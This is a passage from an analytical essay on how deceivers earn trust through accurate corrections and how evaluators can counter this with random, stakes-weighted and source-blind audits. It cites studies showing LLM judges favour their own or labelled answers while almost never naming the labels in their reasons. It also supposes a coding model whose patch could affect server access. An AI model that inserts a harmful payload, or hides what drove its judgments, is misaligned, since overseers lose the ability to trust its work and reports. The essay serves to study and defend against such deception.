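An evaluator can instead choose at random which of a source's claims to check. Suppose two sources have each made 1,000 claims. The first picks out 50 of its own, and all 50 prove true. The evaluator draws five of the second source's claims at random, and all five prove true. The five randomly drawn claims are much better evidence of a source's reliability than the 50 self-selected ones.

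A source that knows which of its claims are true can present 50 true ones even if most of the rest are false. The table shows each source's chance of passing its test.

| Share of the source's claims that are false | Chance that 50 claims it chose are all true | Chance that 5 random claims are all true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 20% | 100% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% | 3% |

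Passing the first test has a likelihood ratio of 1, because both reliable and unreliable sources always pass it. An evaluator who thought a source equally likely to be perfectly reliable or wrong 20% of the time should still think so after the 50 claims. Getting all five random claims right has a ratio of about 3, and should raise the evaluator's confidence that the source is perfectly reliable from 50% to 75%.

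The health account's record is of the first kind, since its owner chose to write about magnets and onions. But checking five random claims is also unlikely to expose a source that rarely lies. If only one of the 1,000 claims is false, a reader who checks five has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it.

Adding true claims to a document makes false ones more likely to pass an audit. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) simulates an auditor who checks a fixed number of claims and passes the document if those claims are all supported. With five checks, a document with ten claims, one of them false, passes half the time. Padding it to 80 claims with true ones raises that to 94%. If five of the original ten claims are false, the same padding raises the chance of passing from 0.4% to 72%. These figures follow from the design of the audit, which assumes that the auditor never misjudges a claim. Easy corrections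 can act as padding, so an account that publishes more of them is more likely to pass a fixed number of checks.

The number of checks needed depends on how rare the falsehoods are and not on how much the source publishes. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes audits of companies that run language models for others, gives a formula for this:

number of checks = log(accepted chance of missing the cheating) / log(1 − share of cheating × chance that a check detects it)

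If 10% of answers are dishonest and a check always detects dishonesty, an auditor needs 29 random checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one dishonest answer. If one answer in 1,000 is dishonest, the auditor needs about 3,000. A large publisher requires no more checks than a small one with the same share of dishonest answers, but the auditor needs more checks if a publisher dilutes its dishonest answers with honest ones.

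### Auditing the claims that could do harm

A few checks are better concentrated on the claims where a deceiver would gain most from a lie. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 claims could lead someone to change a medical treatment, and that the lie is one of them. Five checks spread over all 1,000 claims have a 0.5% chance of finding it, but five spread over those ten have a 50% chance, and checking all ten would be certain to find it. Concentrating checks in this way follows from Axelrod's threshold rule, under which a deceiver saves the lie for an important occasion. The case for weighting audits by stakes rests on this arithmetic, not on a trial. It also assumes that the evaluator can recognise a dangerous claim, which a deceiver might present as trivial.

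There is good evidence that random checks outside the audited party's control can make reports more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of these audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

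The researchers changed the system for a random half of 473 plants, assigning each plant an auditor and paying the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The improvement appeared even when the same auditor worked for plants under both systems, so it didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package and cannot say how much the random checks contributed.

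The auditors were trying to please their clients, not to build trust for a later lie. They also expected to be hired again, so the possibility of being caught later could keep them honest. That threat means less to someone who plans to lie once and disappear. A claim from such a source has to be checked before anyone acts on it. If a coding model wrote a patch, for example, the developer would choose which parts to test, and would test any part that affects access to the company's servers before installing the patch.

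### Hiding who made the claim

A reputation can't help a false claim if the judge doesn't know whose claim it is. Names influence human judges. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) in which referees found the same economics paper more novel, relevant and clearly written when it carried a Nobel laureate's name.

Even a filename can change the marks that LLM judges give. Popov asked three of them to mark four of his own texts out of 10 and changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". When the filename named a language model rather than a person or nobody, Claude Sonnet 5.5's marks rose by about 0.1 points on average, while those of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon fell by 0.1 and 0.2. Effects on some individual texts were larger. Claude's marks for one text differed by 0.85 points between the best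 and worst filenames.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose ingredients for a story from a fixed list, so that writing style could not reveal which model had made the choices. Judges scored the same choices about 0.4 points higher out of 7 when told the choices were their own than when told they were another model's. Without labels, the judges showed no preference for their own choices once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

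Asking a judge to explain its verdict is a poor substitute for hiding the source of the answer. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges preferred answers labelled as an expert's to those labelled as an ordinary person's, and ranked answers labelled as coming from a language model or an unknown source lower still, but almost never mentioned the labels in their reasons.

Reviewers may still recognise an author after the name is removed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own, without knowing who had written them. They still favoured their own answers by 1.24 on the study's measure, and revealing the authors reduced this by only 0.09. The models were probably responding to style or formatting. A source with a distinctive style could likewise benefit from its reputation in a blind review, or it could mention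 its earlier successes in the text.

All of these labels told the judge who had written something, whereas the deceiver in credibility laundering earns trust through a record of accurate corrections. Hiding the name should also block the benefit of that record if the judge starts each item in a fresh context. This follows from how the tactic works, but these experiments did not test it. Blind judging also does not help the judge recognize that the payload claim is false. Cai and colleagues' judges accepted many wrong answers from sources with no record because the explanations sounded plausible.

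Judging claims without their sources' records also reduces accuracy, since most good records are genuine. Suppose an evaluator gets 100 claims from a source that is right 95% of the time and 100 from one that is right 20% of the time, and can't check any of them. With the records, the evaluator accepts the first source's claims, rejects the second's, and judges 175 of the 200 correctly. Without them, the best policy is to accept every claim, and only 115 of those judgments are correct. An evaluator could limit this loss by relying on records for claims that matter little and checking dangerous claims regardless of who makes them.

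### What general suspicion costs

A warning against people who correct obvious falsehoods would mostly discredit honest people. If, for example, ten of every 1,000 accounts that debunk health myths were run by people planning to lie, a reader who stopped believing all of them would avoid ten deceivers but lose 990 honest sources. The methods that discredit a deceiver also work on honest sources. Ecker and colleagues warn that disinformers may use occasional past errors to attack people who are generally reliable.

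Broad campaigns against misinformation can also make people doubt true claims. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news about misinformation to 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants then rated the accuracy of new claims, some true and some false. In the United States and Poland, most of the posts made true claims seem less accurate. In Hong Kong, the effects on true and false claims were too small to distinguish from chance.

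In the United States, fact-checks that named the person responsible for a falsehood lowered the rated accuracy of false claims by 0.35 points on a four-point scale, and of true claims by 0.11. People who saw more than about three true claims for every false one would lose more accuracy on the true claims than they gained on the false ones. Hoes and colleagues think most people see a far higher proportion of reliable news than that. Fact-checks that focused on the claim instead of the person had no clear effect on belief in true claims in the United States but reduced it in Poland, so changing the focus does not reliably solve the problem.

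The harm may be brief. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, both the good and bad effects had gone. Most of the posts also didn't change trust in the institutions the researchers asked about, which included fact-checkers. But the posts warned about misinformation in general, and a campaign that told people to suspect fact-checkers could damage trust in them more.

Extra suspicion is especially harmful because people already doubt too much. A review by Pfänder and Altay (2025), *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, found that people can usually tell true news from false, but are more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. According to their slides, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025), the data covered 194,438 participants, who made more errors about true news than about false news in 203 of 303 comparisons. The Italian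 students were an extreme case, as those who had not yet watched a video recognised 77% of the invalid posts but only 32% of the valid ones.

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation adds to this problem. Simchon and colleagues found no general increase in distrust across their 33 experiments. But in Martini and colleagues' trial in Italian classrooms, an inoculation video made students rate both valid and invalid posts as less valid, which improved their accuracy on the invalid posts and reduced it on the valid ones. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a lesson about accuracy helped people recognise false claims that argued for delaying climate action, and had little effect on how they judged true ones. Simchon and colleagues' pooled evidence is much larger, but the classroom trial was closer to how schools would use inoculation.

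*Critical thinking and misinformation vulnerability* reports that a critical-thinking video tested in Colombia made people doubt both real and fake news. The researchers don't count this general scepticism as a failure, because their real news was as polarising in tone as the fake news and doubt might encourage people to investigate both. Their argument depends on people investigating, which few of the Italian students did.

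A warning about staged corrections could avoid much of the harm to honest fact-checkers by telling people to check the new claim rather than distrust the person who makes it. Followers of a health account could keep trusting what it says about magnets and onions, but learn to ask a doctor before changing a treatment on anyone's advice. An honest fact-checker would lose little from this rule, since a doctor would usually confirm the advice.
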